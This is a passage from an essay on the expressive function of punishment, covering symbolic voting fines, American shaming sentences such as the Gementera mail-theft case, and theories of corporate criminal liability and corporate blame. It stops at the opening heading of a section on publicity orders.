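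In both cases, people respond to consequences that aren't written in the statute, such as a crash or a neighbour's contempt. So much of the behavioural claim can fit Becker's view of human motives. The law can change what people do even if they don't accept that the act is wrong.

### What a fine reveals about other people

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole put the point about information into a formal model in *Laws and Norms* (2011). In a simplified version, a person follows a rule when

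*v* + *y* + *μ*Δ ≥ *c*.

Here *c* is what a person gives up by following the rule, *v* is how much he cares about doing the right thing, and *y* is the expected fine he avoids. Δ is how much better people think of those who follow the rule than of those who break it, and *μ* is how much that matters to him, which depends partly on whether anyone can see what he does. He is unsure what other people value, but lawmakers know more about this, so he learns something about it from the penalty they choose.

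Suppose the rule costs him 10 to follow, he values doing right at 3, and he expects to lose esteem worth 4 if he breaks it. His reasons to obey add up to only 7, so he breaks it. An expected fine of 2 raises the total to 9, still too little. But if the fine convinces him that his neighbours take the rule seriously, the esteem at stake might rise from 4 to 6, bringing the total to 11, and he obeys. If he concludes instead that officials needed a fine because nearly everyone was breaking the rule, the esteem at stake might fall to 1. The total would then be 6, lower than the 7 without a fine.

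The same fine can therefore encourage people to comply or backfire, depending on what they infer from it. Lawmakers who understand this may set a heavier penalty than deterrence alone requires if it will show that the public disapproves, or a lighter one if a heavy penalty would reveal that few people obey. Bénabou and Tirole use similar reasoning to explain why a society might give up cruel but effective punishments to show that it is civilised.

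### Symbolic fines for not voting

Voting laws are a good place to look for expressive effects, because some governments declare that citizens must vote but hardly punish those who don't. Funk (2007), in *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, studied Swiss cantons that had imposed only symbolic fines on non-voters. When cantons abolished the duty to vote, average turnout fell significantly. The size of the fall varied widely between cantons and was closely related to earlier turnout.

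Funk also found that turnout did not change when cantons introduced postal voting, which made voting much easier. If saving people a trip to the polling station made no difference, it is hard to believe that removing a tiny fine mattered because of the money. But the comparison is imperfect because postal voting also makes it harder for neighbours to notice who hasn't voted. The convenience may have brought in some voters while the loss of social pressure led others not to vote.

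A law with no penalty gives a cleaner test. The Indian state of Karnataka made voting compulsory without a penalty in 2015, and the University of Georgia's *'Toothless' compulsory voting can increase voter turnout* reports that turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points. But Swiss evidence from the 1920s suggests the opposite. Vaud began fining non-voters 2 francs, more than the average metalworker earned in an hour, while Ticino made voting compulsory without any punishment. Researchers found that the law affected turnout only in Vaud. A law's message may affect turnout in some places and not in others, or voters in Karnataka may have feared a penalty that did not exist.

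To rule out fear of a penalty, researchers would need to ask people what they expect to happen if they disobey. The case that a law's message changes behaviour is strong if people know they face no penalty, or the same penalty as before, and still act differently once the law or its explanation changes. People who never heard about the change should behave as before. Comparing the law with a plain notice that gives the same facts about harm would also help avoid the doubt about the experiment by Kurz and colleagues.

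People want to avoid disapproval, so a law's message can change their behaviour by making them expect more of it. Researchers could separate this effect from a change in values by studying what people do when the people around them can't find out. If a new law makes people vote only where their neighbours can see them, they are probably protecting their reputations, but if they also vote where nobody would know, they may have come to think that they ought to.

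## Shaming penalties and why a leading defender withdrew his support

Some American judges impose shaming penalties, which punish offenders mainly by publicly exposing them as wrongdoers. These sentences rely on people's concern for their reputations. In one drug case, a judge made Takeisha Brunson place a newspaper advertisement that read "I purchased drugs with my two kids in the car." She called the sentence hard but preferred it to more time in jail.

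Shaming penalties are the closest real courts have come to Feinberg's imaginary ritual, which condemned a criminal in public and then let him go. If they work, a state could condemn people clearly without locking them up. *Shaming Punishments* divides these penalties into four types.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatising publicity | Officials spread news of the conviction | A city puts the names of men convicted of soliciting prostitutes on billboards |
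| Literal stigmatisation | The offender or his property carries a mark | A drunk driver has to display a bright "DUI" bumper sticker |
| Self-debasement | The offender takes part in a degrading ritual | A slumlord serves house arrest in one of his own rat-infested buildings |
| Contrition | The offender confesses or apologises in public | A lobbyist writes an account of his crime and sends it to 2,000 others in his profession |

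Ordinary publicity may feel the same to an offender as a shaming penalty, but it follows from a conviction without being part of the sentence. Newspapers may report a trial, but the judge doesn't order them to. American law makes a similar distinction. In their 2005 government brief, *Gementera v. United States*, Clement, Fisher and Shanker cite a Supreme Court ruling that laws publicising sex offenders' details were not punishment because they were meant to inform and protect the public.

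Guilt is harder to separate from shame. Markel (2001), in *Are Shaming Punishments Beautifully Retributive?*, distinguishes them by the purpose of the punishment. A shaming punishment is meant to humiliate the offender by telling other people that he is a bad type of person, so it needs an audience. A guilt punishment is meant to make him see that a particular act was wrong, which can happen without an audience.

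A private letter of apology to the victim fits Markel's idea of a guilt punishment, while a published confession works mainly by exposing the offender, and it hardly matters whether he means it. Some apologies serve both purposes. In Maryland, young offenders have had to apologise on their hands and knees and stayed in custody until their victims and the authorities believed they were sorry.

### Kahan's case for shaming

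Kahan recommended shaming in 1996 because it seemed nearly as cheap as a fine and seemed to condemn as clearly as prison. A bumper sticker announcing a drunk-driving conviction costs almost nothing, and nobody would mistake it for a fee for driving drunk. A Florida appeals court wrote that such penalties "inflict disgrace and contumely in a dramatic and spectacular manner".

Disgrace can also deter people, since someone who loses the respect of others may lose customers or a job as well. Flanders, in *Shame and the Meanings of Punishment*, suggests that most law-abiding people avoid crime because they fear disapproval or want to live up to their own ideals, and shaming threatens them with disapproval directly. Flanders rejects shaming, but he credits its defenders with trying to keep the condemnation in punishment while removing the physical suffering. He also thinks shaming could do what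 Jean Hampton wanted, since a public denunciation can deny that the victim is worth less than the offender.

The savings depend on which sentence shaming replaces. *Shaming Punishments* acknowledges that some offenders who received these penalties would have avoided prison anyway. If a judge adds a shaming sign to a sentence of probation, the state saves nothing and the offender is worse off.

In 1999, Kahan and Eric Posner extended the proposal to white-collar criminals, arguing that the federal sentencing guidelines should use shaming. Fraudsters and embezzlers are rarely violent, so the public doesn't need prison for protection from them, and they usually have good reputations to lose. An executive thinking of dumping toxic waste probably cares what his family, colleagues, customers and fellow health club members would think of him, though he might not care what a mechanic across town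 would think.

Kahan and Posner wrote that shaming might "gratify rather than disappoint the public demand for condemnation". Flanders finds this uncomfortably close to James Fitzjames Stephen's view that punishment should satisfy the public's hatred of criminals.

### The mail thief outside the post office

In May 2001 a police officer in San Francisco caught Shawn Gementera and a partner stealing letters from mailboxes. Gementera had 42 pieces of mail on him, including a government cheque for $1,525. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain recounted in *United States v. Gementera* (2004) that Gementera was 24 and already had a long record of increasingly serious crimes. He pleaded guilty to mail theft.

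The sentencing guidelines recommended two to eight months in prison. Judge Vaughn Walker gave him two months, followed by three years of supervised release, during which he had to obey conditions set by the court. One condition was that he spend 100 hours outside a post office with a sign reading "I stole mail. This is my punishment."

Gementera asked Walker to remove the sign. Walker reduced the 100 hours to a single eight-hour day and added three conditions that lawyers on both sides had proposed. Gementera had to spend four days watching customers ask about lost mail, write letters of apology to any victims he could identify, and give three talks at high schools. Walker also required that the post office have a security guard, and he allowed the probation officer to drop the sign if Gementera could show that it would probably harm him psychologically.

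Under the Sentencing Reform Act, a condition of this kind must be reasonably related to deterrence, protecting the public or rehabilitation, and must restrict liberty no more than those purposes require. An appeals court first asks whether the judge had a permissible purpose, then whether the condition is reasonably related to it.

The list leaves out just punishment. Clement and colleagues argued that a condition may still have a punitive effect as long as it serves one of the listed purposes, so condemnation, which Kahan considered the main advantage of shaming, could not justify the sign by itself.

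The appeal court upheld the sign two to one. Walker had said at the first hearing that Gementera needed to understand society's disapproval, "and that's the idea behind the humiliation". At the second hearing he said that humiliation was not the point and that he wanted to deter and rehabilitate. A mail thief never meets his victims, and Walker hoped that facing people who relied on the post would show Gementera that his crime had harmed someone. O'Scannlain, writing for the majority, read the two hearings together and concluded that the main purpose was rehabilitation.

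On the second step, Gementera objected that Walker had no scientific evidence that shaming rehabilitates anyone. O'Scannlain replied that the court didn't require any, because Gementera had to show that the connection was unreasonable, not merely uncertain. He added that nearly every conviction causes shame. He conceded that the sign was crude and could by itself have led Gementera to withdraw from society, but he gave great weight to the letters and talks that came with it. The majority rejected the claim that eight hours with a sign was cruel and unusual punishment.

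In his dissent in *United States v. Shawn Gementera*, Judge Michael Hawkins pointed out that Walker had spoken of rehabilitation only after the defence challenged the humiliation. The Vindicator reported in *Federal court backs 'shaming' sentence for thief to don sign* that Hawkins compared the sign to colonial stocks and pillories. In *The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Upholds a "Shaming" Penalty*, Colb (2004) notes that Hawkins also called it "simply bad policy".

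Walker's first explanation doesn't fit either side's account very well. He wanted to humiliate Gementera so that Gementera would understand the blame, which is close to what Duff thinks punishment should do, though Duff probably would not have chosen a sign. But the other conditions seem better suited to that aim. A thief who spends four days watching people ask about missing letters will learn more about his victims than one who stands outside with a sign while people walk past. The sign mostly added exposure, which supports Hawkins's view of its purpose. The majority could still be right that the Act gives judges enough freedom to impose the sign.

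State courts have sometimes been stricter. In *People v. Letterlough*, a New York judge ordered a drunk driver, as a condition of probation, to display the words "CONVICTED DWI" on his licence plate. A lower appeal court found this neither cruel nor unusual, but in 1995 the state's highest court struck the condition down because probation was supposed to rehabilitate offenders and the sign was meant to punish. *Shaming Punishments* notes that a judge barred by such rulings from shaming an offender might send him to prison instead, which probably rehabilitates him even less.

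### Shame among strangers

Toni Massaro argued in 1991 that shaming depends on close communities, which most Americans no longer live in. Colonial history gives her argument some support. The pillory was frightening when the onlookers were neighbours the offender would meet every day, but it lost much of its force as towns grew and the onlookers were more likely to be strangers. Likewise, most customers at a San Francisco post office would never see Gementera again.

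Defenders of shaming reply that people still belong to small communities inside large cities, as the executive with the health club does. This is a good answer for executives, but it is less convincing for a thief with several convictions, whose friends may not be shocked by another. *Shaming Punishments* suggests that courts should therefore use shame selectively, for crimes such as embezzlement and tax evasion. But a selective policy could mean that rich offenders carry signs while poor ones go to prison. As DeFord observed about racial differences in sentencing, such a pattern can convey a message nobody intended.

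Massaro also worried about what happens when shame does work. She wrote that it "redefines a person in a negative, often irreversible way". If she is right, shaming most hurts the offenders with the most to lose, who may also have been the least likely to reoffend.

### Handing punishment to the crowd

Guards and officials, who are supposed to follow rules, carry out a prison sentence, but a shaming penalty leaves part of the punishment to passersby. James Whitman objected to this in 1998 because he thought only criminal justice professionals should inflict punishment. He described shaming as "a politics of stirring up demons", because the state encourages people to enjoy degrading someone. On this argument, shaming would be bad for the public even if every offender preferred it to jail.

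Walker seems to have recognized part of the danger, since he insisted on a security guard. But a judge who sets the place and the number of hours still can't control how angry people will be or what they will do with a photograph afterwards.

Flanders agrees with Whitman about crowds but doesn't think this makes prison any better. Prison keeps offenders out of sight, so the public can fear or forget them without asking how the state treats them. Colb similarly thinks people prefer not to know about abuse and rape in American prisons. She suggests that the openness of shaming, the thing most people dislike about it, might be a healthy change for nonviolent offenders.

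Openness does make abuse easier to notice, but that doesn't answer Whitman's worry that people might see the abuse and want more of it. His worry is still a prediction, and whether shaming has that effect is a factual question.

### Dignity and the comparison with prison

In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), Martha Nussbaum argued that people who shame an offender set themselves up as a normal class above him. When the state orders the shaming, it officially endorses that ranking, which she thought a society based on equal dignity should not do. She thought prison need not have this effect, because a state can improve its prisons and taking away someone's freedom for a time need not imply that he is less than fully human. Shaming penalties can't be reformed in the same way, because humiliation is essential to them.

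Kahan replied that critics had "a massive baseline problem". The usual alternative to shaming is prison, which also degrades people and adds confinement, violence and a lack of privacy. Offenders rarely choose jail when they have the option of shame. So a critic who wants to forbid shaming to protect an offender's dignity has to overrule the offender's own preference.

The offender's choice shows which punishment he thinks is less bad, but it doesn't show that either is respectful. Many people might choose a whipping over a year in prison, but Kahan did not think that made whipping acceptable. Flanders finds it odd that Kahan raised many of the same objections to corporal punishment that others raised to shaming without seeing that they applied to both.

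Flanders uses the example of an offender who must spend a week wearing a T-shirt that announces his crime. He can still go to work, see his family and play golf. If dignity were only freedom from interference, the shirt would hardly affect it and prison would be far worse. Flanders thinks this view is too narrow, because a state can insult people without restricting what they do. Koppelman's story of King Rex, whose fines cost his subjects nothing, supports the same conclusion.

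But Flanders argues that if shaming is wrong because it insults people, prison is wrong for the same reason. In a country that prizes liberty as much as the United States does, locking someone up marks him as an outcast, even if the cell is clean and the guards are kind. He concludes that a society committed to equal respect should give up both punishments, and instead denounce crimes symbolically and try to reform the people who commit them.

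This removes the baseline problem but again raises the question of whether the public would take such a denunciation seriously. Flanders accepts Kahan's claim that Americans currently don't see fines or community service as adequate condemnation, but he answers that this convention has no moral authority and that people should try to change it. He admits that he is describing a utopia, so his proposal is of little use to a judge who has to sentence a mail thief now.

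### Whether shaming gives offenders what they deserve

Markel denies that shaming fits retributivism, though its supporters and opponents had both assumed that it does. As he defines it, the weaker form of retributivism holds that the state may punish someone only because he deserves it, and in proportion to his wrong and his blameworthiness. The stronger form adds that the state must punish him whatever the consequences.

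It is difficult to make a shaming penalty proportionate because its burden depends on how an audience reacts. The same sign might end a teacher's career and make no difference to someone without a job. Prison terms and fines also affect people unequally, but a court at least sets the number of months or dollars.

Markel's own theory, the confrontational conception of retribution, treats punishment as a way for the state to confront the offender with his wrong and deny that he is superior to the people who obey the law. Lowering the offender's status is a poor way to do this, because it replaces the false claim that he is superior with the false claim that he is inferior. A guilt punishment fits the theory better, so by its standard the letters and the days at the lost-mail window were the best parts of Gementera's sentence.

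The contrast is less sharp in practice. Gementera's sign named something he had done, and he had to carry it for only one day. A permanent sign in front of a man's house would come much closer to calling him a bad type. Flanders also objects that Markel condemns shaming for lowering an offender's status but accepts prison, which lowers it too. If punishment is mainly a confrontation between the state and the offender, it could in principle take place in private, without the public that Wringe thinks it should address.

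### Kahan's retraction

Kahan withdrew his support for shaming in a 2006 article, "What's Really Wrong with Shaming Sanctions". In 1996 he had assumed that the public would accept an alternative to prison if it condemned crime clearly enough. He now thought that people also care about which values a punishment seems to endorse. Americans disagree about how society should be organised. Some value tradition, authority and close communities, while others care more about equality and individual freedom. A punishment can seem to endorse one of these outlooks and reject the other. He did not change his mind because he had come to think shaming crueller than prison.

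1. People judge a punishment partly by whether it affirms their own values, as well as by whether it condemns the crime.
2. So a punishment wins broad support only if people with opposed values can each see it as affirming theirs.
3. Prison allows this. An individualist can see it as a tribute to liberty, since it treats the loss of liberty as the worst thing that can happen to a citizen. An egalitarian can see that it takes away something everyone has in common. A traditionalist can see it as the community casting out someone who defied its rules.
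4. Shaming does not allow this. People who value close communities and respect for authority may welcome it, but many of those who value equality and individuality see the group ganging up on one person and pushing him down.
5. So shaming is unlikely to replace prison, even though it condemns.

Kahan gave up only the idea that shaming could be a reform most Americans would agree on, and he turned to restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims and make amends, as a more promising alternative. He did not take back the claim that shaming expresses condemnation, and his reply about the baseline still stands. Someone could accept his whole argument for withdrawing support and still think Gementera was better off with a sign than with six more months in prison.

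The argument resembles Kahan's earlier claim that Americans reject whipping because it reminds them of masters and servants. As Nussbaum said, shaming can also imply that some people rank below others. In his retraction, Kahan in effect treats her complaint as a fact about what many voters will feel, without deciding whether she is right.

Markel replied that Kahan was making an empirical claim with little evidence. Premises 3 and 4 are about how people with different values see particular punishments, so testing them would take surveys. Researchers could measure people's values and ask them to choose between a short prison term and a shaming penalty for the same crime. If Kahan is right, egalitarians and traditionalists should accept prison about equally but disagree sharply about shaming. Mott and Solomon's sentencing study doesn't help test this because it didn't offer shaming as an option.

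The limited evidence is mixed. Flanders is an egalitarian who sees prison as degrading, so prison does not reassure everyone in the way premise 3 suggests, though one philosopher is a poor guide to public opinion. Shaming penalties also spread quickly in the 1990s, although Kahan's argument implies that much of the public should have disliked them. Kahan could answer that individual judges were free to impose them without majority support, whereas a legislature would need that support to replace thousands of prison terms.

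### What happens to offenders afterwards

Evidence on reoffending is very limited. *Shaming Punishments*, published around 2000, said it was too early to tell whether shaming deters crime. It expressed hope that a large Australian experiment organised by the criminologist John Braithwaite would help to settle the question. But Braithwaite was interested in reintegrative shaming, which expresses disapproval and then accepts the offender back into the community, so his results can't show whether a penalty such as a bumper sticker deters crime.

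Reoffending is common after prison, so shaming does not have a high standard to meet. O'Scannlain cited a federal study of 300,000 prisoners released in 1994, which found that 67.5% reoffended. But a lower rate among shamed offenders would not prove much, because judges tend to choose shaming for less serious crimes. A fair test would randomly assign offenders eligible for the same short prison term to either prison or shaming.

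It is also hard to say how often courts use these sentences now, because an offender who agrees to a sign to stay out of jail usually can't appeal, so no higher court writes an opinion about his case. *Shaming Punishments* reports that judges kept shaming people who consented, even in states where appeal courts had ruled that judges lacked the authority. The *Gementera* decision gave federal judges in the western states some room to impose shaming sentences, but O'Scannlain limited it to the facts of the case, and judges who follow it will probably need to combine a sign with something like the letters and talks.

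Gementera's own case is weak evidence of whether shaming works. About a week after Walker set the final conditions, the police again found Gementera with stolen mail. He had almost certainly not carried the sign yet, since that was due to follow his two months in prison. He pleaded guilty again, and the court sent him to prison for 24 months.

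## Whether a corporation can be blamed

A judge can shame a mail thief by making him stand outside a post office with a sign, but a company can't be put on display this way or feel embarrassed. Baron Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly said that nobody should expect a corporation to have a conscience, since it has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". *No Soul to Damn*, by the legal scholar John Coffee (1981), adds that medieval church courts excommunicated corporations until Pope Innocent IV ended the practice in the thirteenth century, on the grounds that something without a soul could not lose one.

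Courts still convict companies of crimes. A company's lack of feelings need not matter much if condemnation needs no audience, as Engen thinks, or if it is addressed to the public, as Wringe thinks. Communicating blame to the company is more demanding, because the company itself, as well as its employees, would have to be able to understand the blame and respond to it.

### How a company commits a crime

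In 1909 the New York Central railway argued before the United States Supreme Court that a corporation could not commit a crime. The Court disagreed and borrowed a rule from civil law, vicarious liability, under which employers answer for what their employees do at work. According to *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Friedman, 2000), American prosecutors usually have to show that an employee or other agent committed the crime with the required state of mind, while doing something related to the job, and intending to benefit the company. Courts may also add together what different employees know. If one clerk knows that the waste is toxic and another knows that the pipe leads to the river, the company can count as knowing both, even if no single person does.

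The federal rule makes companies easy to convict, but a conviction may reveal little about the company. A company that forbade dumping could still be guilty because one employee disobeyed. Smith (2022) considers the rule incompatible with the established principles of criminal law, and Gomez-Jara (2020) argues that the state needs substantive reasons to punish a company, not just formal ones.

British law long relied on the identification doctrine, under which a company was guilty of most crimes requiring intent only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will", usually a director, had committed them. The law firm SHMA notes that this test was hard to apply to large companies, where many people share the decisions. A small firm run by its owner was much easier to convict.

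Parliament has relaxed the identification doctrine in two steps. Since 26 December 2023, a company has been liable for economic crimes committed by its senior managers, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extended this to all offences, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. Lewis Silkin's *Rewriting the rules on corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that this can include people in compliance roles. The manager must have acted within their actual or apparent authority, but nobody needs to have authorised the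 crime itself. Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers* gives the official example of a finance chief who lies about the company's accounts.

Britain also has offences of failing to prevent a crime. Watson Farley & Williams mention two, one for bribery under a 2010 Act and one for fraud under a 2023 Act. The fraud offence has applied to large organisations since September 2025. A company has a defence to either charge if it proves that it had proper procedures to prevent the crime.

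Suppose the law forbids anyone to dump waste knowingly, and a night supervisor orders it to save the factory money.

| Rule | Whose crime counts | Is the factory guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| American vicarious liability | Any employee acting within the job for the company's benefit | Yes |
| British directing-mind rule | Usually a director | No, unless a director was involved |
| Section 250 | A senior manager acting within his authority | Only if the supervisor runs a substantial part of the business |
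| Failing to prevent | An employee or other associate who commits a listed crime for the company's benefit | No, because dumping is not on the list |

The offence of failing to prevent a crime best fits an expressive theory, since it blames the company for its own poor precautions. Section 250 has no defence for taking good precautions, so a company is exposed however good its compliance system is (Hargreaves 2026, *Section 250*). Osborne Clarke add that a company can be guilty even when it was the victim of its manager's crime. Before the Act passed, McNeill complained in *Getting corporates in the dock* that the test put deterrence and ease of prosecution ahead of fairness. If a manager deceives everyone else in a well-run firm, it is hard to see what the firm's conviction condemns.

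### Fines that are too large to pay

Once a court has convicted a company, money is usually the main thing it can take. Coffee argued that this limits deterrence. By Becker's condition, a fine must be larger than the gain *Y* divided by the probability of conviction *p*. If *W* is the most the company can pay, no fine can deter it when

*Y* / *p* > *W*.

Coffee imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of being caught. To deter the crime, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. He called this the deterrence trap. A court can threaten a person who has no money with prison, but it can't imprison a company. Coffee also thought detection was often unlikely, because customers who overpay a price-fixing cartel may never find out.

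The trap is a smaller problem for very large companies. Coffee doubted that many could pay $100 million, but in 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty in the United States for cheating on diesel emissions tests.

A company that can pay a fine may also be hard to deter, because its managers decide whether to break the law. Coffee describes a manager who could win a contract by paying a bribe. If he pays, he has a 25% chance of being convicted, which he considers three times as bad as losing his job. If he refuses, he has a 75% chance of losing his job. The two risks are equally bad for him (3 × 25% = 75%), so slightly more pressure from his superiors would make the bribe worth paying. A fine on the company changes his decision only if his superiors change what they reward in response.

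A corporation's fine falls on other people. The company's shares lose value, and its creditors hold riskier debt. If the fine is large enough to threaten its survival, it may dismiss workers who gained nothing from the crime. Coffee anticipated the objection that a fine is a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect later decisions about staff. He replied that companies do cut costs in a crisis, and that banks may refuse to lend to a convicted firm. His claim that customers may also have to pay more if the company has little competition is less convincing, since a company that could profitably charge more would probably have done so before the fine.

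Judges hesitate to impose large fines on companies because they know that innocent people may suffer. After American makers of electrical equipment conspired to fix prices in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. Coffee concluded that cash fines on companies worked mainly as "a kind of public morality tax", which would make them a poor form of condemnation as well as a weak deterrent.

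The threat of enormous penalties can also make innocent companies pay. When several paper companies were charged with fixing the price of cardboard boxes, most settled the lawsuits that followed, for an estimated total of $310 million. Two of the largest fought the criminal charges and were acquitted. A company that settles because it can't afford to wait for a trial has not been shown to deserve blame, though the acquittals don't prove that the other companies were innocent.

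Coffee's main remedy was the equity fine, in which a company would issue new shares to a fund for victims of crime instead of paying cash. If it had nine million shares and had to issue another million, each existing shareholder's stake would shrink by a tenth. The company would keep its cash, so it would have less reason to dismiss workers, and managers who owned shares would lose money too. The equity fine protects workers and customers better than a cash fine does, but it does nothing for innocent shareholders. Coffee also considered publicity as a remedy for weak fines. Coffee (2022) later proposed non-criminal sanctions on the senior managers of a convicted company as a group, arguing that a criminal sentence already treats its shareholders as a group.

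### Whether civil liability would be enough

If a company can only lose money, why does the state need a criminal trial to take it? Vikramaditya Khanna (1996), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, asked what purpose such trials serve and answered "almost none". According to Friedman, Khanna suspected that the Supreme Court had accepted in 1909 that corporations could commit crimes because regulators then had few civil powers. Regulators have since gained many, including powers to demand documents and testimony. Civil courts can impose fines, or could easily be given the power to, without the expensive protections of a criminal trial.

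Khanna also doubted that the stigma of a conviction adds much. Pollution usually hurts people other than the polluter's customers, so the customers have little reason to leave. If the government wants to condemn a company, it can hold a news conference. In a later article, *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation*, he wrote that studies, including his own, found little reason to think corporate criminal liability deters much more than civil liability does.

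Friedman accepts that civil liability may deter at lower cost but denies that deterrence is the only aim. Following Hampton and Kahan, he thinks an offender expresses a false view of what people or things are worth, and a court rejects that view by convicting. A civil court decides how much money would make up for a loss, while a criminal court assumes that the law has already settled what deserves protection and decides whether the defendant knowingly violated it. If companies faced only civil liability, they could in effect buy an exemption from blame. Friedman thinks this would suggest that human health matters less when a company endangers it than when a person does, and would eventually weaken the condemnation of individuals too.

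Friedman argues that to be condemned, a company needs only an identity of its own and the ability to express attitudes, and he thinks companies have both. When buyers approached the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 1999, protesters tried to save what they saw as its unique personality. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court protected companies' right to spend money on influencing a public vote. Friedman infers that companies help to form the community's moral standards, and that it would therefore be unfair to let them escape blame when they break those standards.

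Neither example shows very much. People also attribute personalities to ships and cities. The Court protected the speech largely because of its value to public debate, and speech can have that value even if the speaker has no mind. Friedman admits that companies lack the inherent dignity that Kant's theory of punishment depends on, but he believes an expressive theory doesn't need it.

Friedman's answer to Khanna is stronger. Khanna's comparison leaves out condemnation, and a news conference can't replace a verdict because it requires no proof. But Friedman offers only anecdotes to show that the public attaches more blame to a conviction, and he doesn't estimate what that blame is worth. He also says the verdict matters more than the sentence. If so, a court could condemn a company without the enormous fine that causes most of the problems Coffee identifies.

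### What people blame when they blame a company

In *The Blaming Function of Entity Criminal Liability* (2006), Samuel Buell tries to explain when it makes sense to blame a company. Buell had helped prosecute the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it was charged. He imagines a delivery driver for Acme Express who speeds to protect her bonus and kills a pedestrian. Most people would say that an Acme driver had killed someone. But if ten drivers in different cities each kill someone while rushing to finish their routes, people will start to say that Acme is killing people. The blame grows if Acme keeps hurrying its drivers after the fifth death.

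Buell thinks it often makes sense to blame an organisation, because organisations influence how their members behave. A conviction makes the blame public and authoritative, which damages the company's reputation and gives its members a reason to change how it works. He therefore finds the American rule too broad, since it would apply to Acme after one death as easily as after ten. He would convict a company only if the employee had acted primarily to benefit it. Buell calls this a second-best rule, and it may fail in his own example, because a driver who speeds to protect her bonus is acting mainly for herself, even though Acme's bonus scheme gave her the reason.

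Experiments support his claim that people blame companies, and suggest that they may blame them more harshly than they blame individuals. In 1989 Valerie Hans and David Ermann gave students one of two accounts of workers harmed on a job. Both described the same conduct, but the employer was an individual in one and a corporation in the other. Students judged the corporation more reckless. In 1996 Robert MacCoun found that mock jurors treated companies more severely than wealthy individuals, which suggests that companies' ability to pay doesn't fully explain the harsher treatment.

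Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier reported in 2015 that people see companies as able to think but not to feel. Participants were angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were victims. The public can apparently blame a company without believing that it suffers. These studies don't show whether the blame is literal, though, since someone who calls a corporation reckless may just be thinking of its managers.

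### Whether a company can respond to reasons

Philosophers who think companies can literally be blamed usually rely on an argument like this one.

1. An agent can be blamed only if it can recognise reasons for and against what it does, including moral ones, and act on them.
2. Some organisations have procedures for gathering facts, weighing reasons and making decisions.
3. What these procedures decide belongs to the organisation and is more than a summary of what its members think.
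4. So some organisations can be blamed.

Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's structure of roles and rules determines which acts count as its own. If a director signs a contract after the required vote, the company has acted for the reasons it adopted, whatever the director's private motives.

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the third premise in *Group Agency* (2011). The problem they discuss can arise when a board of three directors decides whether to buy a filter for a factory's waste. Each director thinks the board should buy it only if the waste is dangerous and the filter would work.

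| | Is the waste dangerous? | Would the filter work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes only on the last question, it refuses to buy a filter even though majorities believe that the waste is dangerous and that the filter would work. It could avoid this inconsistency by letting its answers to the first two questions settle the third. It would then buy a filter that two of its three directors think it should not buy. List and Pettit conclude that a group can form judgments that differ from those of most of its members.

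Critics reply that the directors still do all the thinking, because they cast the votes and only they can notice that the rule is bad and change it. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler compared blaming a corporation to blaming a dagger or a Chevrolet. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation*, a law student's note, argues that blame belongs to the people who exercised free will and formed the criminal intent, and that punishing them would spare innocent shareholders.

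A company may be responsible even though its judgments depend on its members. A person's judgments also depend on brain cells, none of which understands a reason. The comparison is imperfect because directors, unlike brain cells, can be blamed themselves, so blaming the company might let them escape blame. But sometimes each person makes a small, excusable mistake and the company's procedure turns these mistakes into a disaster. If the procedure was careless, blaming only individuals leaves out much of what went wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company with one owner who decides everything, because the company's judgment is just the owner's. The first premise doesn't require a body or feelings, so it leaves open whether an AI system could be blamed.

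Even an organisation that meets these conditions can't do everything Duff wants from an offender. It can admit what it did, compensate the victims and rewrite its rules, but it probably can't feel remorse. Buell later became more doubtful about punishing companies. In a 2020 article reviewed by Jotwell, he argued that a company can be blameworthy and deserve punishment, but can't be harmed in the way that deserved punishment requires.

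### A company whose members have all changed

Suppose the factory dumped its waste in 2010 and a court convicts it in 2026. By then every manager has left and every share has been sold. If only individuals can be blamed, nobody now at the factory deserves blame, and prosecutors should look for the former manager.

If the company can be blamed, it matters most whether the procedures that led to the dumping are still in place. If the factory still pays bonuses to managers who cut costs and never asks them what happens to the waste, the new managers have inherited the fault and can learn from the conviction what to fix. If they had already changed the rules, the verdict would still be true of the company, much as it can be true of a man of sixty that he committed fraud at thirty. Buell notes that people talk about institutions as continuing while their members change. But managers who have already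 reformed the factory have little to learn from the blame, so the conviction mainly serves the victims and the public.

The fine is harder to justify, because who ends up paying depends on when news of the dumping came out, which has nothing to do with blame. An investor who paid $100 for a share before anyone knew about the dumping might see it fall to $90 when the court announces the fine. The person who sold it to him keeps the full price, and may also have received dividends from the money the factory saved. If the dumping was public when he bought the share, he probably paid less for it, so the seller bore some of the loss.

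Compensation doesn't raise the same difficulty, because the people downstream still need clean water and the factory caused the damage. A court could convict the factory, make it clean up the river and add only a small fine. On Friedman's view this would still condemn the dumping, but Wringe would want to know whether the people downstream took it seriously.

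## Publicity orders and the loss of reputation after corporate offences

When a factory is convicted of polluting a river, the people downstream can't take the conviction seriously if they never hear about it. Newspapers may ignore the trial, and the factory's owners have good reason to keep quiet. A publicity order makes a convicted organisation announce its offence and sentence.

Courts had similar powers long before anyone proposed them for large companies. Under an English law of 1822, magistrates who convicted a baker of adulterating his bread could put his name, address and offence in a London newspaper and pay for the notice out of his fine. According to Jeremy Bentham, people regarded the notice as a harsher punishment than the fine. Fisse, in *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations* (1971), collected such examples and argued that courts should sentence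 companies to publicity as well as fining them.

### Fisse's proposal

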